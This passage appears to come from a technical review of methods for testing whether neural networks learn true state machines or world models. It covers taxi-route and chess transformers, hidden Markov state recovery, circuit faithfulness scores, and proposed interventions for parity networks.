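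- Sequence distinction takes two sequences that lead to different states. It compares the shortest continuations that are legal after one but not the other with those that the model treats this way. Recall is the share of the true ones that the model gets right.

A continuation counts as allowed if the model gives each of its symbols a probability above a threshold, which was 1 per cent in the main experiment. These "compression" and "distinction" tests use only the model's outputs, whereas Zhang and colleagues later used the same names for overlaps between active neurons.

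The main experiment used turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections. Transformers learned from shortest routes, from shortest routes on maps with slightly altered distances, or from random walks.

| Training routes | Next turn legal | Intersection read by a probe | Compression | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
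| Shortest, altered distances | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

All three models score very well in the first two columns, but none passes the compression test. The low scores also had practical consequences for the model trained on shortest routes, which completed only 6 per cent of its journeys legally when the researchers replaced 10 per cent of the turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest. The model trained on random walks still completed all of its journeys legally. Language models of the time had similar gaps. GPT-4 solved every seating puzzle it received but scored only 0.21 on compression.

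For parity, the tests have to compare the network's answers, because both 0 and 1 are always legal. Two prefixes with the same parity must get the same answer after every suffix, and two with different parities must get opposite answers. Suppose a network counts correctly only up to 28 ones. Prefixes with 2 and 10 ones are both even, but a suffix with 20 more ones brings the totals to 22 and 30, and the network is reliable only at 22. The compression test would show that the network does not treat the two prefixes as one state. However, a network that is right on every tested string passes both tests, no matter how it computes parity.

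Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 transformers on chess games and used adversaries to search for legal games that make a model reply with an illegal move. One such game is enough to show that a model has not learned the rules exactly, and the search needs no probability threshold. Their best adversary always plays the legal move after which the model gives the highest probability to an illegal reply.

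These attacks succeeded against all 24 models, although those trained on the largest datasets chose legal moves at least 99.75 per cent of the time in ordinary tests. One model trained on 16 million human games lost to the best adversary in fewer than 40 per cent of games after familiar openings, but in 86 per cent after 60 random opening moves. Many models also became unreliable once a game exceeded 150 moves, the length of the longest training games.

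Balogh and Jelasity also attacked the models through a probe that reads the board from the last layer. In the models trained on the three largest datasets, more than 80 per cent of the illegal moves this attack produced were also illegal on the probe's board, so a readable position did not prevent them. The models may still use board information in earlier layers, which the probe did not read.

### Recovering states when the truth is known

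*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested recovered states against the known true states of a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits a visible symbol at each step. The process had four states and six symbols. Three versions used the same transition probabilities but differed in how clearly the symbols revealed the state.

For each version, X trained five two-layer transformers to predict the next symbol in 40-symbol sequences. All 15 came within about 0.02 nats (0.03 bits) per symbol of the best possible prediction. X then recovered and tested the states in four steps.

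1. Group the residual vectors into four clusters with k-means.
2. Match the clusters to the true states, using part of the data.
3. On new sequences, count how often each cluster follows each other cluster.
4. Compare these frequencies with the true transition probabilities by their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match.

| How clearly symbols reveal the state | Trained | Untrained | Shuffled labels | Random labels |
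|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 | 0.359 |
| Moderately | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 | 0.359 |
| Barely | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 | 0.359 |

When the symbols clearly revealed the state, the recovered transitions were far better than those from shuffled labels, but an untrained transformer did almost as well. This is because even random weights preserve the information about the state that the symbols carry. Training clearly improved recovery only in the middle version, where the symbols were moderately clear. When the symbols barely revealed the state, recovery was no better than with random labels, although the transformers still predicted almost optimally. A second set of transition probabilities gave the same pattern. Sparse autoencoders, which represent activations with a small number of active features, did not improve recovery.

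Linear probes predicted the probabilities of the hidden states about as well from the activations of untrained transformers as from those of trained ones. On trained activations, they explained 92.5 per cent of the variance when the symbols clearly revealed the state and 77.7 per cent when they barely did, figures that alone would have overstated what the networks had learned.

X also intervened on the activations. In one test, it replaced the vector at position 12 with the average vector for a chosen state, then compared the output with the true symbol probabilities for that state.

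| How clearly symbols reveal the state | No change | Chosen state's vector | Wrong state's vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly | 0.785 | 0.323 | 0.938 |
| Moderately | 0.385 | 0.188 | 0.394 |
| Barely | 0.0393 | 0.0223 | 0.0228 |

The figures are KL divergences, so lower is better. In the first two versions, only the chosen state's vector brings the output closer to the target. In the last version, the wrong vector brings it just as close, so the improvement doesn't depend on the state. Swapping in real vectors from other sequences gave a similar result. Vectors from a different recovered state changed the output more than vectors from the same state, by 0.227 with clear symbols but only 0.002 when the symbols barely revealed the state.

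These interventions show that the recovered states affect the model's predictions, but they do not test whether later outputs follow the transition function. Zhang and Li tested this in recurrent networks by swapping parts of the hidden state. X also gave the clustering the correct number of states and used the true labels to name the clusters. Neither the number of states nor the labels are available for an unknown system.

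For parity, an experimenter would have to change the transition score to count transitions separately for each input bit, since a 0 should keep the state and a 1 should switch it. With random bits, the next state is "even" or "odd" with equal probability, whatever the current state. Without separate counts, all four transition frequencies would be one half, and shuffled labels would score as well as correct ones.

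### Scores that rank the worse circuit higher

Researchers often look for the circuit behind a behaviour by removing connections and checking whether the remaining ones still produce it. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined faithfulness, the score that guides this search. Faithfulness measures how close the circuit's output probabilities stay to those of the full network when the experimenter replaces the signals on all excluded connections with values from another prompt, average values or zeros.

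The study covered ten partly synthetic networks with known circuits and four tasks in pretrained language models, such as choosing the right name in a sentence and completing an acronym. Geng and colleagues compared pairs of circuits of equal size and tested whether the one with higher faithfulness also reproduced the network's behaviour better on new prompts. On most tasks, they measured this as the share of the circuit's answers that matched the full network's. In all of these tests, the connections outside the circuit carried values from other prompts.

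The comparison used circuits from four search methods. ACDC removes connections whose replacement has little effect. EAP estimates each connection's effect from gradients, EAP-IG averages gradients over several points, and Edge-SP learns which connections to keep. For the four language-model tasks, the table gives the percentage of circuit pairs in which the worse circuit had the higher faithfulness.

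| Method | Values from other prompts | Average values | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9 | 23.1 | 44.1 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4 | 46.2 | 37.6 |
| ACDC | 20.6 | 25.2 | 39.9 |
| Edge-SP | 13.2 | 18.8 | 42.9 |

Reversals also occurred when the researchers built the candidates by swapping components of known circuits, so the search methods are not the only cause. In one such set, for a year-comparison task, zero ablation reversed the ranking of 53.4 per cent of the pairs, and the circuit with the higher score was on average 26 percentage points worse. Two other measures of faithfulness had the same problem.

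Geng and colleagues attribute the reversals to the replaced signals, which make the remaining components work under unfamiliar conditions. They took 100 reversals that had persisted on new prompts and restored some of the original signals outside the circuits. Some choice of signals corrected the ranking in 96 cases, and in 60 cases restoring about 5 per cent of the available groups of connections was enough.

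Many of the reversals are small. When signals were replaced with values from other prompts, the worse of two discovered circuits was typically one or two percentage points behind. Each test used 100 prompts, so some of these differences may be noise. The behavioural measure also replaces signals, and a circuit can match the network's answers without being its mechanism. The study therefore shows that faithfulness can predict behaviour poorly, but it does not measure how often the searches find the true mechanism.

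Such a score would be even less informative for parity. Suppose a candidate circuit for a merging network lacks only the connection that carries one block's parity. If the experimenter replaces the missing value with that block's parity from a random string, the answer is right half the time, as often as for a circuit with no useful connections. If the experimenter uses the average value, ½, the XOR formula r(a + b) − 2r(a + b − 1) gives ½ whether the other input is 0 or 1. The score would therefore give almost no indication during a search that only one connection was missing.

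### Several algorithms for one network

Several explanations of the same network may all get perfect scores. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is the parity of two bits. They found 85 circuits in it that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit had an average of 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates. They also proposed two different algorithms in advance, and both passed every intervention test.

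In further experiments, widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. XOR is an extreme case because it has only four possible inputs, which leaves few ways to rule out an explanation. Counting, merging and stepping through the states are also the same calculation on two bits, since all three add the bits modulo 2.

The three methods give the same answers on short strings, though they differ internally on longer ones. Errors on strings with unusually many or few ones would suggest that the network counts ones, but possibly only within blocks. Reordering the input, which Zhang and Li tried on permutations, does not help tell the methods apart either, because the order of the bits does not affect parity.

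Comparing activations can reveal differences between networks that don't show up in their outputs. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) hard-coded six transformers to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sorted the list and two counted. They made 100 variants of each, all at least 96 per cent accurate, and measured how well linear maps could convert one network's activations into another's. The similarity score, which runs from 0 to 1, averaged 0.43 among the sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting programs.

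A researcher could build counting, merging and stepping networks for parity and compare a trained network with each. The comparison also requires variants of the trained network, which Sun and Toneva make by altering components outside its circuit. An error in identifying the circuit would therefore affect the result.

### Interventions that could separate the methods

Li and colleagues used activation patching to distinguish methods for tracking permutations. For parity, the definitions of counting, merging and stepping imply different outcomes for the three interventions below. These outcomes are predictions, not experimental results, for ideal single-pass networks that answer after each bit of 10110110, which has five ones.

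| Intervention | Stepping | Merging | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip the encoded parity of bits 1–4 at position 4 | answers 4 to 8 flip | answers 4 and 8 flip | only answer 4 flips |
| Copy the vector at position 8 after layer 2 from the run on 00111110 | answer 8 stays odd | answer 8 becomes even | answer 8 stays odd |
| At position 8, average the attention outputs from the runs on 10110110 and 00100110 | answer 8 stays odd | answer 8 stays odd | answer 8 becomes even |

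In a stepping network, every later state depends on the state after bit 4, so flipping that state changes all the remaining answers. In a merging network, layer 3 fetches the parity from four positions back, so position 8 reads the changed value but positions 5 to 7 do not. A counting network computes each answer from its own count and does not use earlier parities. The experimenter would have to make the change at every layer in turn and look for the widest effect, because in all three networks a change after the last layer affects only one answer.

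The copied vector comes from a string that also has five ones and ends in the same two bits. Only the parities of the two halves differ, being odd then even in 10110110 and even then odd in 00111110. The merging network would combine the odd first half of 10110110 with the odd second half of 00111110 and output "even".

Averaging a network's activations for two strings shows whether it counts ones. The strings 10110110 and 00100110 have five and three ones, so their attention averages are 5/8 and 3/8. The midpoint is 4/8, which represents four ones in a counting network and so changes its answer from odd to even. The other two networks represent the same relevant parities for both strings, so averaging changes nothing. The test works only if the experimenter averages the activations before an MLP converts the count into a parity.

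Trained networks may combine methods. A network that counts the 1s in each half and then merges the results should answer "even" both after the copying test and if the experimenter averages the first half's counts, 3 and 1, at position 4.

Where possible, these tests copy whole vectors or change a known quantity, because a search for the right direction can find one that changes the output as expected even though the model hardly relies on it. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues looked for a "carry the one" variable in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that adds two-digit numbers with 99.1 per cent accuracy. Swapping values along one direction changed the tens digit as changing the carry would, for example turning 27 + 64 = 91 into 81. But deleting the two dimensions involved left accuracy at 98.8 per cent, so the model hardly needed them, although Sutter and colleagues note that other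 components may have compensated.

The same thing could happen with parity if a counting network also contained an unused trace of the first half's parity. A search could link that trace to the direction that controls the answer, and swaps would then flip the answer just as merging predicts. Deleting the trace would expose the error, because the counting network's accuracy would stay the same, while a merging network's accuracy would fall to chance without the first half's parity.

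An untrained network is another useful control. Sutter and colleagues showed in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that a flexible enough map can match even a network with random weights to an algorithm. If a search finds the parity automaton in an untrained network, finding it in a trained one is little evidence that the trained network uses it.

To support the claim about longer and more unusual inputs, the experimenter would have to repeat the interventions on inputs such as strings longer than those in training and strings with very few or very many ones. If an intervention still has its predicted effect on a longer string but the final answer is wrong, the network still uses the same method and the error probably lies in one part of it, such as fetching the right bit. If the effect disappears, the network no longer follows the recovered automaton on those inputs.
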